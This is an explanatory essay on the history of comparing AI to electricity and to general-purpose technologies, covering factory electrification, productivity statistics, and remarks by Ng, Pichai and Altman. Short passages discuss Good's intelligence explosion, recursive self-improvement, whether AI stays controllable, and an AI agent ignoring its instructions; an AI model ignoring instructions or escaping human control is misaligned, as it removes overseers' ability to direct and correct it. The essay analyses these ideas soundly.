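# AI as electricity, general-purpose technology and normal technology: the history of a comparison

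## General-purpose technologies, diffusion and takeoff

Since the mid-2010s, people who build, study or govern artificial intelligence (AI) have often explained it by comparing it to electricity. Economists have made the comparison more technical by classing AI with steam power and computers as a "general-purpose technology". In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave it another form in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Other writers reject the comparison and describe AI as a new workforce, or as an agent that will improve itself until it far exceeds human ability.

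All of these descriptions are framings, or claims about what kind of thing AI is. They differ from forecasts, which are claims about what will happen and by when, and which can be checked once that time has passed. Choosing a framing means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to reason from. Someone who classes AI with electricity will expect a long wait before it visibly raises productivity, because electricity took nearly forty years to do so after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Someone who thinks of AI as something like a new species will reason from quite different cases. Framings also come with advice. Narayanan and Kapoor call theirs a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it.

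Framings are also much harder to refute than forecasts. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. It didn't, and the website Boys Who Cried AI now lists his prediction as a failure. But in 2026 people were still basing arguments on his account of what such a machine would set off.

Much of the dispute is about which class AI belongs in. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this alone makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems logically right, since an epidemic can also start gradually and then spread quickly.

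### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term into growth theory in the 1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, put their three criteria in plain words. The technology should spread to most sectors of the economy. It should keep getting better, and so keep lowering costs for its users. And it should make it easier to invent and produce new products or processes. (Economists often shorten the term to "GPT", which invites confusion, since that is also the name of a family of AI models.)

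The electric motor meets all three criteria. Jovanovic and Rousseau traced the electric share of horsepower in fifteen branches of American manufacturing, from printing to rubber. In 1894 the median branch's share was about one percent. By the time adoption levelled off around 1929, every branch had adopted electric power, all at nearly the same time. Engineers meanwhile made motors small and cheap enough for each machine to have its own. The motor also made new products possible, including the domestic refrigerator and the washing machine.

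The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had huge consequences, but it does not qualify as a general-purpose technology because it did one job for one industry. The economic historian Alexander Field used it to ask whether the category is useful, since this single-purpose device had large effects on productivity while the felt-tipped pen, which people can use for almost anything, had almost none. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the theory allows other technologies to have large effects too. They rule out the pen because it has close substitutes, whereas much of modern industry would stop without electricity. On their account, a technology belongs to the class because of how it connects to other technologies, regardless of the size of its effect on the economy.

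It is not always clear which technologies count as general-purpose. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the three traits to some degree. Some scholars count only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) has a longer list that includes the factory system and chemical engineering. A technology may also become general-purpose only gradually. Bekar and colleagues observe that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious date when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. Calling a young technology general-purpose is therefore partly a prediction about its future.

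The expectation that a general-purpose technology will bring its benefits slowly comes from the history of a very small number of technologies and does not follow from the definition. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity grew more slowly in both the electricity era and the computer era than in the decades just before each. But Bekar and colleagues show that only the early mathematical models made such a slowdown inevitable, and that the economists who wrote those models designed them to produce it. Later models allow a general-purpose technology to raise growth without a slump.

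### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which the AI code editor can illustrate. Invention is the development of new methods, in this case the large language model, which learns from vast quantities of text to generate text, including computer code. Innovation is the development of products that use the method. Here, a company builds an editor that uses the model to make changes a programmer requests in ordinary English. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise, or laws and habits to change.

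Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses this same product. His example of early adoption is individuals who make simple apps with AI. For the far end he gives "extreme personalization", presumably software that people have made to fit only themselves. He also matches each stage with a kind of evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure models. "Uplift" studies measure how much a product helps people in their work. Surveys track adoption, and economic statistics track diffusion. Even a very high benchmark score is therefore rather weak evidence about the economy.

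Forecasters talk past one another when they ignore these distinctions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the moment a capability exists from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Language models drafted most of the report, which was produced for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. It points out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

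### Two measures of productivity

Economists look for the effects of diffusion in productivity statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the American figures, publishes two main measures. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together; in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of BLS Productivity Statistics* it has an older name, multifactor productivity. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

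growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in output − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose a bakery buys ovens that raise its capital by 30%, keeps its workers' hours the same and bakes 20% more bread. Labour productivity rises by 20%. If capital earns a third of the bakery's income, the ovens account for 10 of those 20 percentage points, and total factor productivity rises by only about 10%.

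The difference matters for AI because AI requires so much equipment. A country that builds many data centres may raise its output per hour just by giving each worker more capital, with little change in total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is also calculated as a remainder, so it includes whatever statisticians have failed to measure.

### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Much of the case against comparing AI to electricity starts from the idea that AI might design better AI, whereas electricity did not design better power stations.

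Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Recursive self-improvement, loosely defined, is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in May that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company merged.

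The idea goes back to Good's 1965 paper, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

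"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises give a series of improvements without fixing how large each one is or how long it takes. Suppose each generation of machine improves on the last by a gain *r* times the size of the previous gain. If *r* is one half, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never reaches 2. If *r* is exactly 1 and every generation takes a year, progress is steady rather than explosive. An explosion needs gains that hold up or grow while the time between them shrinks, or gains that compound fast enough that the time between them matters little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, treats Good's argument as a question about how much growth comes from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, and calls that an open problem. Salvaggio doubts a different step. Recent models have improved most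 at tasks where a computer can check the answer, especially coding, and Salvaggio thinks it does not follow that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

Good also attached a condition that people who quote him often leave out. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes him as saying that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Whether machines do as people wish is a separate problem from how fast they improve.

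### How fast, and tool or agent?

Those two problems let us classify every framing of AI by how fast it expects AI's effects to come and whether it treats AI as a tool or an agent. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, without a person approving each one. Both answers come in degrees, and some writers don't choose between tool and agent. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats AI as both capital and "synthetic labor". The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, and there are examples of all four combinations.

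| | AI as a tool | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effects over decades | *AI as Normal Technology* | Self-driving cars |
| Effects within a few years | Highly capable AI with no goals of its own | Good's intelligence explosion |

The top-left and bottom-right entries are the familiar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should control, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. In Good's account, a machine takes over the work of design and surpasses the people who built it.

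Self-driving cars show that an agent can take a long time to develop. A self-driving car decides for itself when to brake and change lanes, yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that its development took more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round of learning on real roads. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* imagined the AIs of a normal-technology world as something like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, a character with a mind of its own and about as dangerous as a person.

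Sarma and colleagues argue that a system could count as AGI by economic standards without autonomously pursuing goals. They also note that software can reach its users almost at once through the cloud. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Together, these points suggest that AI might change the economy in a few years even if it remained a tool and people still chose every use.

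Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this independence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explain that their economic case is about barriers to diffusion and their safety case is about control, and that one can coherently accept either without the other. But they think a compromise between their view as a whole and its rivals may be inconsistent.

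The worry has some substance, because evidence on one question can bear on another even when the two are logically independent. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI would help deploy itself, in which case its agency would speed up its deployment. Conversely, if a person must approve each thing an AI does, that limits how fast it can change anything.

### Ordinary and enormous

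"AI is like electricity" can mean that AI is an ordinary technology that will spread as earlier ones did, through firms and institutions that people run, and stay under human control. It can also mean that AI will change almost every part of economic life. Electricity fits both descriptions, so people easily shift from one meaning to the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as both "normal" and transformative. In the *Guide*, they admit that some readers mistook "normal" to mean "mundane". They write that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they feared it would not convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception. Zeytoon-Nejad uses the comparison only to argue about the size of AI's effects. The largest gains from electrification came in the industries that used electricity, and on this argument AI could likewise create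 most of its value outside the AI industry. The argument does not depend on whether AI is easy to control.

Other technologies can fit one of the two claims, ordinariness or magnitude, without fitting the other. The felt-tipped pen was ordinary but had small effects, while Good's ultraintelligent machine would have enormous effects and be nothing like ordinary. The claims also require different evidence. Figures on how many industries use AI, and what they gain from it, bear on magnitude, while an AI agent that ignores its instructions is evidence about ordinariness, even if the damage is slight. Someone who is reassured to hear that AI is "like electricity" has taken in only the claim about ordinariness, since electricity also remade the factory, the home and the city.

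## Before AI: why electricity took decades to raise productivity

In a book review in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for years, yet by one careful measure total factor productivity grew only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, down from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966. Economists called this the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) sorts their explanations into three kinds. Some economists thought statisticians were failing to measure the gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford and Oxford, thought large gains were possible but would take decades, because firms would have to change so much else first.

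David had made this case in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". A dynamo generates electric current, and David used the word to stand for electric power as a whole. An earlier version of the article, *Computer and Dynamo*, points out that someone in 1900 could have said about dynamos what Solow said about computers.

### From line shafts to a motor for each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which draws on engineering journals of the time, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Estimates of the power needed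 to keep them turning ranged from about a third to three quarters of the engine's output. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Edison began to sell power. Most replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

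In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. This arrangement, which engineers called group drive, let a firm run one department at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and put departments in separate wings. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for generating power was usually no more than 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

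The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while the machines in a group seldom all ran at heavy load at once. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

They were thinking mainly about the cost of power, but the larger benefits came from redesigning the factory. Once the overhead shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could carry loads to any part of the building. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines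 and workers. These reports came from early adopters, who may have done better than most. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. Economists who write about AI still cite this redesign, for example in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

The table shows these arrangements alongside electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery, based on horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

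| Year | Electric share | How factories drove their machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | Steam engines and water wheels turned line shafts; in a few plants a motor did so |
| 1899 | 5% | Line shafts still predominated; some new plants used group drive |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive was spreading; unit drive was mostly for large machines |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive was a major form of electric drive; unit drive was gaining |
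| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive was the most common method |

The dates in the right-hand column are less certain than the shares because nobody collected comprehensive data on which system factories used. Devine inferred the dates from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The number of motors alone explains little of this change. In figures that Devine reproduces, the electric share of factory power more than doubled from 1909 to 1919, but output per hour rose only 12%. Over the next ten years, as unit drive and new layouts spread, output per hour rose 72%.

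Two other facts point to electricity. The surge was broad, with 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries speeding up, which is consistent with a common cause. Output per unit of capital also rose by half in the 1920s, after falling for forty years. This fits with electrification, which eliminated heavy shafting and kept machines busier. David and Wright find that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

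But other things changed too. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods spread in the same years. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electrification and the new labour market together, so we can't treat all of it as a delayed effect of electricity.

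Comparing factories within one state removes some of these national influences. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) does this for North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Well-run firms may have electrified sooner, which would exaggerate the effect. Average wages rose, but workers received a smaller share of income. The study attributes delays in adoption partly to missing innovations in power transmission and finance, so better managers could not have removed all of the delay.

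The delay also varied between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a later adopter can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Yet Britain gained less from electrification than the United States did. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s.

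### Why each side waits for the other

David's explanation concerned particular technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which appeared in its final form in 1995, offered a general one. In their model, one industry improves a general-purpose technology and many other industries use it. The central assumption is what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "innovational complementarities": when the general technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. The reverse is also true, because industries that have invented more uses for the technology will pay more for a better version. If *V* is the gain in one using sector, *z* the quality of the general technology and *T* the level of the sector's own technology, the assumption is

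∂²*V* / ∂*z* ∂*T* > 0

In words, raising either *z* or *T* increases the return from raising the other.

Suppose a motor manufacturer can spend 12 to design a better motor, and two sectors, printing and textiles, can each spend 9 to redesign their machines. In each sector, either improvement alone produces a gain of 4, but the two together produce 20. If everyone invests, the total gain is 40 and the total cost is 30, so society is better off by 10.

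Now suppose that the price of motors splits every gain equally between the manufacturer and the sector. With the better motor, redesigning the textile machines would raise the gain in that sector from 4 to 20. The textile firms would keep only 8 of the extra 16, and the redesign would cost them 9, so they don't redesign even if they are sure that the better motor is coming. The printers reason in the same way. Without redesigned machines, the better motor would produce a gain of only 4 in each sector, and the manufacturer would collect 4 in total after spending 12. So nobody invests, and society misses the net gain of 10 even though everyone has calculated correctly.

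If redesign costs 6 instead of 9, the result depends on expectations. A sector that expects the better motor will redesign, because it would gain 8, while one that doesn't would gain only 2 and will wait. The manufacturer needs both sectors to redesign, because it earns an extra 16 from the new motor if both do but only 10 if one does. Everyone may invest or everyone may wait, and in either case no one gains by changing course alone. The textile firms won't get a better motor unless the printers redesign too, but the printers receive nothing for providing that benefit.

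In the full model, firms choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if suppliers and users deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late". Closer dealings can help. In 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company offered to cover part of the cost of redesign by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free.

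This explains why investment may fall short, but not how long the delay will last. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* added a sequence in which a new general-purpose technology arrives, firms invest in the things that must go with it, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until enough of those things exist. Bekar and colleagues pointed out that economists designed this and other early models to produce a slump. Economists later developed a related argument about measurement, the productivity J-curve, and applied it to AI.

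### Did computers repeat the pattern?

Computers followed electricity closely in some ways. David compared computers' share of the services American businesses got from their equipment with electricity's share of factory power. In the late 1980s, when people began to discuss the productivity paradox, computers had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century. By that comparison, Solow was looking for the productivity gains too early.

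Jovanovic and Rousseau also found, however, that electricity spread more broadly, while information technology was more "revolutionary", with prices that kept falling steeply. The productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era than in the electric one, even though a technology that becomes cheaper so quickly might be expected to pay off sooner.

David gives one reason for the slow productivity gains from computers that has no close parallel in the history of electricity. In the 1980s the personal computer displaced machines built for one task, such as dedicated word processors. It could do far more, but people had to adapt it to each job, and they spent a lot of time learning and adjusting new software. Documents looked better, but the organisation of work changed little. David acknowledges that no figures show whether a different path would have been better.

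American labour productivity growth recovered to about 2% a year in the late 1990s, but David thought it too early to say whether the improvement would last. David and Wright also warned against using the history of electricity to predict when computers would raise productivity. They thought this history showed that disappointment in computers was premature, but not that a surge in productivity was certain.

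### Choosing the cases in hindsight

Their warning also applies to the category of general-purpose technologies. People usually recognise one after it has succeeded, so the standard examples leave out technologies that spread slowly and then had little effect. In 1899, sixteen years after the first factory motors, an observer could not have determined from productivity statistics which kind of technology electricity was, because a great technology in its early years and a disappointing one can both go a long time without visible gains.

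The category is also loose. Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw proposed four criteria: much room for improvement, many kinds of use, a place in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. Their resulting list includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers and the internet. David and Wright, who use the concept themselves, worry that it "may be getting out of hand" and suggest that some entries are branches of others. They treat Ford's assembly line, for instance, as a branch of electrification. If the assembly line is counted separately, electricity accounts for less of the 1920s surge. A large economic benefit doesn't settle whether a technology belongs in the category, as Alexander Field's example of the cotton gin showed.

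For these reasons, the causes of electricity's delay are a better guide to another technology than how long the delay lasted. There were five main causes, and they don't all apply equally to other general-purpose technologies.

### The causes of delay

1. **Old plant still in use.** David and Wright think this explains most of the slow adoption before the 1920s. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs 90 a day to run and an electric one costs 70, and that either costs another 30 a day to build and finance. A firm that needs a new factory will choose electricity, at 100 against 120. A firm that already has a steam factory will keep it, because 90 is less than 100. One shoe factory in Maine drove its machines from a line shaft until 1962. This cause affects any technology that has to replace durable equipment, but it matters much less if the new technology can work with the equipment firms already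 have.

2. **Missing infrastructure.** In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Cheap power from utilities required long-distance transmission, large steam turbines and regional networks, along with investors to pay for them and regulation by states instead of towns. By 1919, purchased electricity ran 57% of the capacity. The need for a new physical network was largely particular to electricity. Some later technologies need one too, while others can use networks that already exist.

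3. **Missing complementary inventions.** In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools for belts, and a 1928 textbook described only a "trend" towards building the motor into the machine. The cheapest motors, which ran on alternating current, could not easily vary their speed, so they suited few tasks until manufacturers adopted more specialised machines. Every general-purpose technology faces this cause to some degree, because part of what defines the class is that its members prompt further inventions. How long those inventions take depends on the technology.

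4. **Reorganisation.** Manufacturers had to stop thinking of electricity as a substitute for the steam engine and start planning factories around it. It is tempting to assume that every general-purpose technology demands this, but steam did not. Devine notes that when American factories moved from water power to steam, they kept their shafts and belts and needed nothing like the same changes in layout. Reorganisation therefore delays only those technologies whose main benefits depend on it, as electricity's did.

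5. **New skills.** Electrified factories needed people who could follow instructions, learn a succession of routines and work reliably, since a mistake at one machine could hold up the rest. American high schools had expanded in the decades before the 1920s, and employers took attendance as a sign of these qualities. In Britain apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them, which David and Wright suggest is one reason Britain gained less. Most general-purpose technologies call for some new skills, but the delay depends on how many people already have them and how quickly others can learn.

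## From 2014: AI compared to electricity and fire

The people who turned "AI is the new electricity" into a slogan were interested in how widely electricity had spread, and said little about why its benefits took so long to arrive.

In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kevin Kelly (2009), a co-founder of *Wired*, suggested that people might "apply mindfulness wherever we now apply electricity". He expected cheap AI that was present everywhere to disrupt people's lives hundreds of times more than electrification had. Most of it would go into ordinary things such as vending machines, shoes and tax returns. He also expected that, unlike electricity, this AI would learn and improve itself, and that it would exist on the web, where each click would make it a little smarter.

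His better-known version appeared in *Wired* on 27 October 2014. "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize," he wrote, meaning that businesses would add AI to the things earlier businesses had electrified. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), who quotes the article at length and agrees with it, places Kelly "firmly in the AI-as-a-tool camp". Kelly pictured a cheap and reliable "common utility" that people would notice only when it failed. He expected it to be "supremely boring" even as it transformed the economy and much else. He contrasted it with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and thought companies would advertise their best AI as free of consciousness, since nobody wants a self-driving car to be distracted by an argument.

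Kelly also predicted that for the next ten years, 99% of the AI people dealt with would be narrowly specialized. The forecast is hard to score. By October 2024, well over a hundred million people were using general-purpose chatbots, but specialized systems such as spam filters and recommendation systems still ran behind most of what people did online.

A few months after the *Wired* article, Kelly (2015) wrote in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us. He compared AI to electricity to describe how people would get it and where they would use it, and to aliens to describe what kind of mind it would be.

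### Ng: every industry, one second at a time

Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain research project, gave the comparison its best-known form. In January 2017, while chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he gave a talk titled "AI is the New Electricity" at Stanford's business school. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he and his colleagues had been using the analogy for about half a year.

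Ng argued that electricity had transformed transport, manufacturing, agriculture and health care. He said AI had already transformed web search and online advertising, was about halfway through transforming logistics, and was just beginning on health care. He had a hard time thinking of any major industry, except perhaps hairdressing, that AI would not transform "in the next several years".

Much of the talk was about what AI could do, which was still fairly limited. Ng said that almost all of its economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to map an input to a response. For instance, given many emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, it learns to mark new ones. Baidu had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of audio with transcripts. Ng's rule of thumb for product managers was that AI could do, now or soon, anything a typical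 person can do with at most one second of thought.

Lynch (2017), in Stanford's write-up of the talk that March, quotes both the electricity comparison and Ng's statement that AI was "still extremely limited today relative to what human intelligence is". The two claims are compatible. An electric motor can only turn things, but nearly every factory had things that needed turning. Similarly, a program that makes only one-second judgments could change many industries if they all depend on such judgments.

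Ng also said that AI was held back mainly by a shortage of talent, because someone had to fit the AI to each business, and secondly by a shortage of data. In a later talk, which *alexkras.com* transcribed as *AI is the New Electricity* (2017), he added that an industry usually has to move its activity onto computers before AI has anything to learn from. Health care was partway there and education was further behind. At Stanford he had also said that companies were still working out how to organise AI projects. Electricity had also been delayed by a lack of skills and complementary investment and by the need to reorganise, but Ng did not make the connection.

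He used a different analogy for the fear of killer robots. Repeating an earlier remark, he said that worrying about them was a little like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed there yet, so he would not know how to work on the problem productively. He was happy for perhaps ten people in the United States to study killer robots, but he thought the work was getting far too much money and that the fear distracted people from job losses, which he considered the real danger.

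This argument has two weaknesses. Ng's main evidence was that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, but a machine can pursue a goal without being sentient, as any chess program does. He also assumed that useful work cannot begin until the danger is close. That may have been right in 2017, but it needs separate support, because some problems take so long to solve that work must start well before the danger is close. The electricity comparison does not provide that support, and Ng did not claim that it did. Still, someone who heard both analogies together could easily conclude that AI was safe because it was like electricity.

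### Pichai: more profound than fire

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said at a town hall in San Francisco in January 2018 that AI "is more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire" (Gizmodo, 2018). He repeated the comparison at Davos later that month without the "I dunno", and called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He made the claim again at Davos two years later, as Bloomberg News reported in *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020), and on *60 Minutes* in April 2023. On *60 Minutes* he offered some explanation, saying that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" and will one day be far more capable than anything people have seen (Fortune, 2023).

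Gizmodo objected that the servers that run AI need electricity. This refutes Pichai if we measure a technology's importance by what people would lose without it, because losing electricity would mean losing AI too. But AI could still be more important than electricity if we measure by how much a technology adds to what people already had.

Ng and Pichai use electricity in different ways, although they sound as if they agree. Ng predicted "an equally large transformation", so electricity is his model. The comparison makes AI familiar, because his audience knew roughly what electricity had done to industry after industry. They could go back to their own companies and start collecting data and hiring people. Pichai makes AI seem vast by predicting that it will surpass electricity. Since he uses electricity only as a minimum, we can't learn much from its history about how AI will turn out. His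 comparison with fire adds danger, and Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) reported his message as "useful but dangerous".

Ng's claim is also easier to check. Someone could refute it by naming a major industry that AI had not changed, but there is no standard way to measure whether one technology is "more profound" than another.

Neither speaker mentioned that electricity took nearly forty years to raise productivity visibly. "About 100 years ago," Ng said, "we started to electrify the United States". A hundred years before his talk was 1917, thirty-five years after Edison began to sell power, so Ng left out most of the delay. He was speaking loosely to business students, and it would be unfair to treat a round number as a claim about how quickly technologies spread. But if we count forty years from about 2012, when by his account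 AI had taken off, we reach the early 2050s, which is hard to reconcile with "the next several years". Pichai said only "one day", without giving a date.

### Intelligence on a meter

At an infrastructure summit in March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that intelligence would become "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would buy "from us on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* explains that the meter would count tokens, the small units that a model processes and generates. Altman added that he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that he admitted "didn't quite work".

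A customer's bill can rise even as the price of a token falls. If the price falls to a tenth and the customer uses twenty times as many tokens, the bill doubles. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said one person at OpenAI was using about 100 billion tokens a month, and acknowledged that cost had become a "huge issue".

In an interview at Stanford in June 2026, Altman made a comparison closer to the history of electricity than Ng's or Pichai's. According to 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, he said that early power companies sold light at night rather than electricity as such, because most people did not know what electricity was or why they would need it. Altman thought AI did not yet have an equivalent to electric light. This is close to the economists' point about complementary inventions.

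By September he was using electricity as a warning. He told ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as keeping electricity out would have been a century ago. "You have to use it," he said, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026), though he accepted that governments might regulate it differently. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, drew a stronger conclusion from the same comparison. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*, Huang says that countries should treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and that every one of them needs to build its own infrastructure. Altman replied that they could rent capacity abroad. Here Altman seems to have the better of it, because a company can sell computing across an ocean through existing cables, which is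 rarely practical with electric power. (Huang's company also sells the chips that fill data centres.)

The comparison did not persuade everyone. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes hundreds of people protesting outside the meeting, many of them about data centres. In late October Altman conceded in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that when people hear AI will be a new industrial revolution, they think "maybe the last one wasn't that good and this one sounds worse".

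### What a real utility would have to accept

Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, answered Altman by pointing out that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. Some rules set safety standards, such as those for wiring and appliances, and others control what a power company may charge and whom it must serve.

The blog RoboRhythms lists what the second kind would mean for OpenAI in the United States. A regulator would set maximum prices per token and approve large investments in advance. OpenAI would have to serve all customers, including poor ones, and could not raise prices or withdraw a service without filing for permission. The blog also expects a cap on profit margins of typically 8 to 12%. In practice American regulators usually limit the return on the capital a utility has invested, and work out its income roughly like this:

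permitted revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

An AI utility might have $100 billion invested in data centres, $30 billion a year in running costs and $20 billion a year in depreciation. With a permitted return of 10%, and ignoring taxes, it could collect $60 billion a year. If its service were worth $200 billion a year to customers, they would keep the other $140 billion. They would also carry some of the risk, because they might have to keep paying for approved data centres that turned out to be unnecessary. Gizmodo suspects that shifting this risk to customers is the attraction. It notes that OpenAI's chief financial officer had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for the company's investments, though executives later withdrew the suggestion. But Altman did not ask for a subsidy when he described the meter.

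Governments regulate electricity prices largely because one set of wires serves each district, so customers can't easily switch suppliers. Several companies sell AI over the same internet connection, which weakens the case for price control unless most of them disappear. The case for safety rules doesn't depend on monopoly, since toasters have to meet a safety standard even though competing manufacturers sell them.

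### Where the analogy breaks

A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, but a customer can buy the same number of tokens from two AI models and get a working program from only one. The difference was larger in 2017 because, as Ng told his audience, nobody could simply download a package and apply it to a business. General language models have since made AI more like electricity in this respect, because one model can translate, summarise and write code on request. Customers still have to check the results, which they don't have to do with electricity.

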